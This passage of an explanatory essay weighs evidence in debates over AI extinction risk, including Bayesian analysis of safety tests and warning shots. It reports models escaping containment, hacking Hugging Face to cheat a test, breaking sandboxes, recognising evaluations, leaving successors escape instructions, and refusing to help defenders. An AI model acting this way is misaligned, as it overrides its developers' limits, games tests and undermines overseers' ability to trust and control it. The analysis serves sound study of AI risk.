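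| Apollo project | 30% | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| P versus NP | 30% | 40% | 21% | 90% |
| Impossible | 10% | 40% | 7% | 100% |

The overall chance of doom falls from 57% to about 47%. This change is real but limited, because researchers would often manage to fix a fault in a weak model even in the hardest worlds.

The scale changed Häggström's mind about how openly Yudkowsky should voice his pessimism. He had thought that such a respected pioneer should be less outspoken, because gloom might discourage younger researchers. He now thinks that if Yudkowsky has come to believe, after decades of work, that alignment is at least as hard as P versus NP, other people need to know. If Yudkowsky kept quiet, he could help create a false consensus that the problem is easy, and a company might then release an AI that only looked safe in the laboratory.

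Evidence that alignment is easy wouldn't guarantee survival either. Hubinger has said that if developers only have to train away faults that are easy to detect, the problem is at the trivial or steam-engine end of the difficulty scale, where he doesn't expect them to fail. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies that people would probably still die unless governments and developers took the danger more seriously. Early steam boilers often exploded, and engineers learned from the explosions. The chance of doom at each level of difficulty therefore depends on how carefully companies work, which a laboratory result can't show.

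### Should GPT-4 have changed MIRI's mind?

The longest argument about whether pessimists respond to evidence is about GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. It generally did what people meant, but in the 2000s and 2010s, people at MIRI had often explained the danger with stories about wishes that go wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's, you ask a genie to get your mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out. Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

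Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that MIRI should have concluded that alignment was easier than it had thought. Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, separates three things an AI developer might want:

- an AI that understands human values
- a usable statement of those values, which tells people how good or bad any outcome is
- an AI that cares about those values and acts on them

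Barnett argues that GPT-4 can state human values in a form people can use. Anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as sensible as an ordinary person's. MIRI had treated this as a hard problem. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected a superhuman AI to understand people, but an AI that understands values might still lie about them or say nothing. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people.

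Barnett also found signs that MIRI had expected AI to gain its abilities in a different order. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger later acknowledged that neither of them had expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people at science in general. If AI had learned to understand language only at the very end of its development, nobody would have had time to use that ability to make it safe.

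Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. The hard part, he said, is getting something into an AI's preferences rather than its picture of the world. The complexity of human values makes this harder because developers have more to get into the preferences and more ways to get it wrong. He compared GPT-4's knowledge of ethics to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but better ones are no reason to expect that anyone can build it.

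Soares added that answering moral questions as well as a person isn't enough. A superhuman AI would push its idea of a good outcome much further than any human has, so small errors that never matter in ordinary life might become disastrous. Somebody else pointed out that developers could always have dialled a random phone number to get a human's opinion, and this had never solved alignment. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a stranger is slow and knows little about the AI's situation. A language model can be part of the system that makes the decision, though the AI would still have to follow its advice.

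Both sides could be partly right. Suppose that in 2015 a pessimist thought humanity would survive only if researchers found a usable statement of human values, which he gave a 30% chance, and then got AI to care about it, which he gave a 5% chance. He put survival at 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%. If he concluded from GPT-4 that researchers had practically achieved the first step, he should have raised his estimate to 5%. That would more than triple his estimate but still leave a 95% chance of doom. If he had instead given the first step a 90% chance in 2015, he should have raised his estimate only from 4.5% to 5%.

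So the size of the change depends on what MIRI's researchers believed beforehand, and they hadn't attached numbers to the separate steps. Barnett has the stronger historical argument, because people who thought it was easy to state what humans value in a usable form probably wouldn't have spent so much time telling stories about it. Yudkowsky is right about the main point, because an AI can know what people value without caring about it. A year later Barnett stood by his argument but regretted his careless wording, which had led many readers to think he was accusing MIRI of expecting AI not to understand people.

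The behaviour of later models supports Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding what people want and caring about it. A model that cheats on a programming task can usually recognise that its user wouldn't want this, so it isn't misunderstanding a wish as Mickey's broom did. But models do what people want most of the time, so the cheating doesn't show that making AI care is nearly impossible. One of Yudkowsky's critics asked how anybody could tell that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them, and neither side can answer that from conversation alone.

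Soares eventually named a test he didn't expect the next generation of models to pass. Developers would train a model only on text written before 1990, then ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted it would come up on its own with the kind of indirect answer alignment researchers have proposed, such as having the machines work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. He wrote that success would be some evidence that AI could think originally about the problem. But it wouldn't generally mean people could rely on the AI's idea of what they want, because subtle flaws in its model of human thinking could add up to a very different future.

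### What the results of 2026 add

In November 2026 Anthropic rated its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low risk for unsafe high-stakes behaviour. In one test, models ran in a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

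The low rating shouldn't reassure MIRI much, because its argument concerns AI far more capable than this. Yudkowsky and Soares could have predicted the same rating and still expected everyone to die. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is better evidence because it shows that a company can greatly reduce a dangerous behavior while making its models more capable, which is more probable if alignment is fairly easy. But a developer would see the same fall if the new model had only learned to avoid the behavior in situations that might be tests.

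Suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests of an early version of the model by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Recent models in general have become harder to monitor.

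Research done by AI is more encouraging. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The experiment could easily have failed, so Christiano's hope that AI will speed up alignment research now looks more plausible.

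The word "measurable" in its description is important because the agents could try an idea, look at the score and try again. Nobody has a score for whether a superhuman AI would turn on people, so somebody has to judge whether a safety proposal would work. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. Two newer models scored close to chance in November, and a third scored below it. AI can therefore already improve safety techniques when it has a good measure of success, but it is poor at recognising good techniques without one.

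AI is now solving famous open problems in mathematics, so a place near P versus NP on Olah's scale no longer means that a problem is hopeless. But a computer can check a proof line by line, while people would have to decide for themselves whether to trust an AI's proposal for aligning its successor, and the AI may have an incentive to mislead them.

*My AI Opinions* responds to this worry by arguing that a misaligned AI would want its successor to share its aims, so it would have a reason to do excellent alignment research in secret. It would also have to produce convincing fake results for people, which is harder than simply doing bad work. Alexander thinks that careful oversight could plausibly catch this, and that developers could also play several AIs off against one another. If he is right, some deception would be easier to detect, but his argument assumes that overseers can recognise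 faked research, and the *TASTE* results suggest that AI overseers can't yet do so reliably.

### When a model suspects a test

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model might also pass. Suppose someone puts the probability of doom at 80% and assumes, for simplicity, that doom will follow if and only if a certain model is misaligned. If an aligned model passes the test 99% of the time and a misaligned one passes 20% of the time, a pass is about a fifth as probable when the model is misaligned. A pass therefore lowers the odds of doom from 4 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1, or a probability of about 45%.

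If misaligned models often recognise the test and behave well until it is over, and so pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the odds of misalignment only from 4 to 1 (80%) to about 3.6 to 1 (78%). The result sheet looks the same whether or not misaligned models are doing this.

The table also includes a more extreme case, in which a misaligned model recognises 96% of tests and always passes those, and passes 20% of the others. It therefore passes 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 96.8% of all tests.

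| Misaligned models that pass | Chance of a pass, as the pessimist sees it | Doom after a pass | Doom after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 45% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 92% | 78% | 98% |
| 96.8% | 97% | 80% | 93% |

A pessimist who expects misaligned models to recognise tests already thinks the company will probably announce a pass, so the announcement hardly changes her view. This follows from the averaging rule behind Carlsmith's bound, because news that someone fully expected can't change their view much. It is reasonable for her to discount a good result from such a test, but it would be stubborn to also discount one from a test that misaligned models usually fail.

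The British figure of 96% doesn't mean that the extreme case is true. The model considered that it might be in an evaluation, but an honest model could do the same, and the figure doesn't show that this changed its behaviour. Still, until researchers know how suspicion affects behaviour, they can't say how often a misaligned model would pass, which makes a pass hard to interpret.

Running more tests may not help. If a misaligned model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of ten tests, ten passes would lower the pessimist's estimate of the probability that the model is misaligned to 61%. But if nine out of ten misaligned models recognise every test and the tenth recognises none, the second pass adds almost nothing to the first. Tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work would be more useful, as would ways of looking inside it that don't depend on its behaviour.

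### Whether anyone could refute the pessimists in time

If good test results mean so little, it may seem that nothing could prove the pessimists wrong until superhuman AI has arrived and left people alive. Barnett and colleagues make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose method they compare to theology. They say both use long chains of abstract reasoning about immensely powerful beings that don't exist, and both end in a day of judgement. They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable, but they do want predictions about the systems that come before it. They think the theory would most naturally predict that AI will plot to kill everyone when it meets situations it never met in training. Millions of people use AI in such situations every day, and hardly anyone catches it doing this.

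In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, S.K. denies that the theory predicts this. S.K. argues that no present AI could take over the world or even keep itself running without people, so an AI with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying. That is a good answer to the complaint, but it means that pessimists can't treat harmless everyday behaviour as evidence for their view either, and need other evidence.

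S.K. gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about them on Reddit. Barnett and colleagues can call blackmail and antisemitism distinctly human, but an urge to spread messages about spirals is much harder to explain that way. The example supports the claim that training can produce drives nobody intended, though this drive is far from one that would kill people.

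Yudkowsky says he has made few predictions about earlier systems because it is easier to predict where things will end up than how they will get there. This is sometimes true. If you kick a football off the top of a rocky hill, you can be sure it will end up at the bottom even if you can't predict a single bounce. But you can be sure only because you have seen many things roll downhill. Nobody has seen what superhuman AI does, so pessimists need some other way to show that their theory is reliable, and the obvious way would be to make correct predictions about earlier systems.

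Optimists have a similar problem, since someone who says that people will always be able to correct AI in time can explain away every failure short of catastrophe by pointing out that people did correct it. A claim that is hard to check in advance may still be true, but near certainty about it is hard to justify. This objection is therefore equally strong against risk estimates of 99.5% and 0.1%, and much weaker against an estimate of 20%.

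Soares has suggested that optimists would do better to describe at least one hopeful future in full detail than to wait. He asked Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, to do this in a discussion of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), after Shah said that he thinks about many possible futures and sees no reason to concentrate on one. Soares argued that people who consider one feature of the future at a time can easily combine features that don't fit together, like someone who claims to imagine a number that is both odd and even. For example, an optimist might expect fierce competition between companies when she thinks about prices and great caution when she thinks about safety. Writing out the whole story would force her to explain how both could be true.

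Christiano's comments in the same discussion suggest why detailed stories might not settle much. Everyone knows that any detailed story about the future is improbable. Yudkowsky rejects hopeful stories because they break some general rule that he believes all such futures must follow. Other people see the same feature as just one more unlikely detail, so they would need evidence for the rule before accepting his objection.

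Some of MIRI's claims can be tested now. If researchers could read a model's aims and correctly predict what it would do in new situations, that would be strong evidence against the claim that developers have little control over what an AI will pursue. Researchers don't need a superhuman AI to test this. The claim that safety methods will fail when AI becomes powerful enough to take over is harder to test, but developers can check whether a method that worked on one generation of models still works on the next. Yudkowsky and Soares could say beforehand how likely they think this is. If they gave each method an even chance and ten in a row kept working, they would have to explain a result they had given about a one in a thousand chance, provided that the models hadn't recognised the tests.

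## Whether an accident would wake people up

When people weigh evidence about a shared danger, they usually also watch how others react to it. Many people who are calm about AI assume that if the danger became serious, some event would make this obvious and everyone would act then. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that no such moment would come.

### The smoke-filled room

His argument begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a small room, then gradually filled the room with white smoke through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of the eight groups of three students, only one reported it within four minutes and only three ever did, although the smoke became thick enough to make them cough. In another version, two of the three people were actors told to look unconcerned,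 and only 10% of the real participants reported the smoke.

Of the groups of three, 38% raised the alarm, compared with 75% of students who were alone. If each group member had been as likely to report as a student alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

Psychologists call the usual explanation pluralistic ignorance. Each student is unsure whether the smoke is dangerous, tries not to look worried and glances at the others, who are doing the same. Suppose one of them thinks there is an even chance of a fire. She sees that the other two look calm, and assumes each would be half as likely to look calm if there were a fire. Her odds of a fire fall from even to 1 to 4, or 20%. But the others look calm only because they are watching her, so their calm is almost no evidence and she should have stayed near 50%. All three can make this mistake and decide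 there is probably no fire, although nobody has checked.

Yudkowsky thinks people in this position are mainly afraid of looking foolish. Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that other people's calm stops someone from seeing the smoke as dangerous. If Yudkowsky is right, people will act once acting stops being embarrassing, but if Latané and Darley are right, people still need to be convinced that something is wrong.

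Bystanders don't always do this badly. In 2011 Fischer and colleagues pooled more than 100 studies and confirmed that people help less when others are present, but the difference was smaller when the emergency was obvious. The podcast Skeptoid cites camera footage of public conflicts in three cities, where somebody was more likely to help when there were more bystanders. A street fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam. Signs of danger from AI are more like the smoke, since even experts disagree about what they mean. Still, an experiment on a few dozen students with a few minutes to react is weak evidence of what governments will do over several years.

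### Yudkowsky's case that there is no fire alarm

Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would act as a fire alarm for AGI, because people would be able to dispute every sign of it until it existed. A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It does this even though it is poor evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky thinks smoke coming from under a door is better evidence, and he couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

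Even the people closest to an invention can fail to see that it is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky argues that the date of an invention depends on what the leading group knows. Ordinary experts know less than that group, so one who can't see how to build AGI has learned little about how far away it is.

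He tested this on a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers, including a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. He concluded that people who couldn't easily say what was impossible in two years shouldn't be confident about the next few decades.

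Other researchers had written that they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI seemed really clever in conversation. Yudkowsky thought these signs would appear only when AGI had more or less arrived.

He also suggested that people examine their own hesitation by imagining that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and that everybody on Earth accepts this figure and agrees on what to do. If acting would feel much easier in that world, they are really worried about what other people will think, and waiting for better forecasts won't remove that worry.

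Part of his prediction has held up well. He imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and neither achievement led everyone to agree. But he also expected people to remain about as uncertain as in 2017 until very near the end. That looks less accurate, since the heads of the leading companies have signed a statement about extinction and several forecasters have moved their dates to 2027. He could answer that 2026 may be very near the end, which nobody can rule out yet.

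### How worry grows without an alarm

Grace (2021) agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious than they should be, but she doubts that fire alarms solve this problem even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even when an alarm rang. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay the bill before leaving, though Grace isn't sure how well supported that explanation is. She thinks people who do leave often go because someone in charge tells them to, or because the noise is unbearable.

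In her experience, people who smell smoke usually act before it kills them. One person asks whether anyone else can smell it, another agrees, and a third gets up to look. She thinks societies come to worry about larger dangers in much the same way.

Her examples include the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that industrial chemicals called CFCs were destroying it, and several countries banned some uses of them. But a smaller group of people had already been worried and investigating. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also started with a few people, and other scientists resisted it until the end. The bombing of Hiroshima came closest to alerting the whole world at once, yet Japan hadn't surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

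These cases show that people can take a danger seriously without a single decisive event, but not that this happens quickly enough. People had years to measure the damage to the ozone layer and could still repair it. If superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and nobody can correct the first serious failure, a process this gradual might be far too slow. Someone who expects a few decades of increasingly capable but correctable AI has much more reason to share Grace's relative optimism.

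Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke will set one off and makes a rule that everyone must leave when it rings. They write the rule when there is no fire, so nobody can accuse them of panicking. She jokes that someone could install alarms in every building that go off when AI reaches GPT-7 and ring until the responsible authorities have checked it.

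A more practical version would be a rule, agreed in advance, that a particular test result stops a project. AI companies already set thresholds for themselves, such as the one that METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed. However, a company that sets its own threshold also decides whether it has reached it and what to do next, even though stopping could lose it money. The rule would be more trustworthy if somebody with no stake in the project enforced it.

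### Why a warning shot could be wasted

A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable for everyone to react to a danger at once. A warning shot is a harmful or frightening event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt effective action. A rule that stopped companies from training any model that failed a certain test could work as a fire alarm even if nobody had been hurt. A stock market crash caused by AI traders could be a warning shot, but people might still wait for someone else to react first.

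There is a good case that warning shots would matter. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that governments usually react to events and find it hard to justify rules against dangers nobody has seen. After an accident, campaigners can ask politicians to respond to a failure that has already happened, so politicians might be able to discuss even a pause in development.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an accident would wake people up. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they recall that around 2010 people sometimes said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Researchers have since seen both, and there was little reaction. The incidents were easy to dismiss because they happened only some of the time, in artificial tests, and the models may have been playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares think early failures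 may always look minor like this, because an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't do a tenth of the damage a superintelligence could.

Repeated alarms can then make people less responsive. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the same website, explains that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. Other people correctly dismiss the claim, but they still remember it as foolish after the technology has improved. Science fiction prepared them for a sudden "bright red line", but the change is gradual, and they get used to ignoring the signs as they slowly become clearer.

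It is reasonable to discount an alarm because the last one was false, if there is no more evidence for the new one. Someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever he makes toast needn't run outside each time. But if he starts storing petrol in the kitchen, the earlier false alarms are no longer a good guide. In the Lemoine effect, people make the mistake of applying their judgement of an old model to the much more capable ones that have replaced it.

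People may also blame the wrong thing for a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any disaster that leaves survivors to come from a much weaker AI, because a superintelligence able to kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first. If a terrorist used such a weaker AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better one to defend against pandemics.

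Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID. Before the pandemic, experts had warned that careless laboratories might let a dangerous virus escape, and they were especially worried about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more infectious. Scientists still argue about whether COVID came from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares don't take a side, but they think even a remote chance that such research had killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. When they wrote in August 2025, the research was continuing around the world with few restrictions, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

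The comparison with COVID is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that people would ignore an AI disaster with a clear cause. Many people never accepted that a laboratory was to blame for the pandemic, so they saw no reason to restrict laboratories. The parallel would be closer if investigators had traced the virus to a particular freezer and governments had still done nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give two examples of people responding forcefully. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes, and six of the seven later Apollo missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. The engineers could do this because they understood every part of the spacecraft, whereas AI developers can't trace a model's behaviour to its cause in the same way. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of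 Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. Both responses depended on the shock and on having people in place who knew, or thought they knew, what to do next.

### Eight conditions

In 2026 a group of researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI published eight conditions for a successful warning shot and tested them on several imaginary disasters. The table applies the conditions to one of these, a pandemic that somebody starts with the help of AI.

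| Condition | What it means | An AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | Plausible, because safeguards against this kind of misuse are imperfect |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the larger catastrophe | Uncertain, because governments might be too busy with the pandemic to restrain AI |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes |
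| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment, not a gradual change | Yes |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds | Yes |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did | Doubtful |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful |
| Response ready | Well-placed people have a suitable policy prepared | Not assessed, because it depends little on the type of disaster |

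A pandemic could kill millions of people and still fail as a warning about superhuman AI. Scientists haven't settled where the 1918 influenza or COVID began, and it would be even harder to show that someone had needed an AI's help to start a pandemic. An AI company might not have kept the relevant conversations, or might prefer not to look for them. Doctors would probably also use AI to fight the disease, so the public could end up wanting more of it. The researchers note that COVID caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.

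The list helps find weak points in a hopeful story, but an event need not meet every condition to provoke a major response. The attacks of September 2001 led to a war with Iraq, though there was no good reason to blame Iraq for them. The condition about backlash also depends on what the researchers count as success. They want governments to restrain AI development, so they treat a disaster that leads only to better defences as a failed warning. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from careless companies might count stricter security and independent inspections as a success.

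### The break-in of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's computers. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before it knew whose AI had done it. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the models responsible were its own. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face founder who had suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated. The founder found it "quite mind-blowing" that it had all happened autonomously.

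OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models got out of the isolated system OpenAI had put them in and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have material related to the test, broke in and took information that helped them cheat their way to a higher score. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes most of this to a research model it used only internally, and accepts that the models' actions were at odds with the goals of the tasks it had given them.

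The incident meets the first condition, since it happened, and others like it seem likely. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". In April Anthropic had disclosed a smaller incident. It discovered the problem when a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from a model that shouldn't have been able to send it.

It was also timely, because it happened while developers could still shut the models down and before anyone had built superhuman AI. A warning in July 2026 would leave governments a decade or more to act if superhuman AI is that far away, but perhaps little more than a year if the most aggressive forecasters are right.

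People also can't respond to an incident in time unless they hear about it. Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose this one. Laws in California and New York apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander credits OpenAI for coming forward, but wonders whether it did so because the police were already investigating, and how many similar cases nobody has heard about.

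The incident's main weakness as a wake-up call was its lack of visceral impact. Nobody was hurt, and most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some security experts had expected it to take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act. This incident was much less frightening than a nuclear reactor accident.

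Earlier cyberattacks suggest that disruption to daily life makes more of an impression than technical skill. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline, and people panicked and queued for petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. The Hugging Face break-in also made little impression on the public, and it caused no power cuts. It did make an impression on specialists and some officials, which may matter more than public fear if those officials can act on it.

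It was certainly sudden. The attack took place over a weekend, and the public learned what had happened within five days.

Whether the attack was unexpected depends on what people believed beforehand. Peter Wallich, a policy expert formerly at the UK AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that until recently people had often dismissed this kind of misbehaviour as science fiction. Anyone who had dismissed it should have been surprised and should now reconsider. But Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Alexander wasn't surprised, because models had been finding odd ways to cheat on tests for years and had recently become at least as good at hacking as the best humans.

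*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, finds people's surprise at the July attack more surprising than the attack. In an August letter to OpenAI, state attorneys general had cited reports of several earlier warning signs inside the company, including an agent that had left future versions of itself instructions on how to escape. People who knew about such things had little reason to change their estimates in July, because expected news is uninformative. The incident mainly informed people who hadn't been paying attention, and a warning shot needs to reach those people.

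This also counts somewhat against the Lemoine effect. Models had escaped from tests before, so on that theory the next escape should have drawn little attention. Instead it made headlines around the world, probably because the models had attacked another company. People may get used to misbehaviour in a laboratory but not to misbehaviour that has a victim. If that is right, though, the second or third victim could get much less attention than the first.

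As a warning, the incident was strongest on attribution, because the company that built the model said that AI was involved. In a pandemic, investigators might never establish whether it was. But people argued a lot about what had gone wrong. Jake Williams, a security researcher, strongly suspected that OpenAI had simply failed to control its test. Heidy Khlaaf told Booth that systems of this kind are notoriously insecure, and that this one wasn't truly sealed off. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that saying the AI "went rogue" let OpenAI blame the model for the company's own mistake. Others suspected that OpenAI was advertising, since a model that can break into a company unaided sounds like a powerful product.

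Hugging Face's chief executive drew a different lesson, saying that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company had used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American ones kept refusing to help. Within days Nvidia had launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open AI security tools, which Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* regards as mostly a lobbying effort. Hugging Face's complaint was reasonable, but Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted something close to this, that companies would respond to an AI accident by calling for more AI.

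Alexander concedes that the safeguards were off, that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, and that OpenAI may have set the test up badly. Some people also argue that the models were only doing what they had been told. He replies that misalignment was always going to look like this. In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips is also doing what it was told, which was to make as many paperclips as possible.

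Both explanations can be true. Weak containment explains how the models got out, but not why they did what they did next. Someone who blames only the containment will fix it, which is worth doing while models are not yet very capable. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, told Booth that companies should improve containment but also prepare for a world in which even the best practices aren't good enough. The incident counts as attributed to AI if it makes people blame AI in general, but it works as a warning about superhuman AI only if it also makes them ask what the models were trying to do once they were out.

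## What moved AI researchers

The Hugging Face break-in made its strongest impression on people who already worked on AI. They had been able to hear the arguments for years, and had seen models do things that many of them had expected to take decades. Some had become very worried, others had hardly changed their minds, and a few had been worried all along.

### What Gates heard in 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

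At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 called the first argument valid, and 55 called the second valid. At least 18 called the first argument valid at one moment and invalid at another. Those who objected often said that testing would catch the problem, or that developers would solve it in the ordinary course of building AI. Some assumed other people were already dealing with it.

Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, examined what distinguished people who accepted both arguments. Believing that AGI would arrive was nearly a precondition for worrying about it. People who accepted both arguments also had better citation records and worked at higher-ranked universities on average, so they weren't a fringe. But Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of them are probably due to chance.

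Having heard of AI alignment before made only a modest difference to whether researchers accepted the first argument. About half of those new to the subject accepted it, and they were 30 of the 55 people who did, so an argument can evidently persuade a researcher at first hearing.

Five or six months later Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it. There was no comparison group, and a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean more worry. Nobody in that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, so what people say in an interview may not be a good guide to what they do later.

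In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns also asked 28 researchers to rate introductory readings. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field and disliked philosophical ones, with Carlsmith's coming last. Readers of the study pointed out that the favourite, a series of blog posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, hardly discusses existential risk. The ratings may therefore show which texts researchers find agreeable rather than which ones change their minds.

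### Familiarity and worry

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field investigated whether sceptical researchers had rejected the ideas behind AI safety or had never encountered them. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of conference papers, and got 111 replies. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of them.

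| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary. 63% had at most heard the phrase "instrumental convergence", the technical name for MIRI's point that almost any goal gives an AI reason to avoid being switched off. (The paper's summary states that only 21% had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) The people who knew least were also the least worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought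 we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

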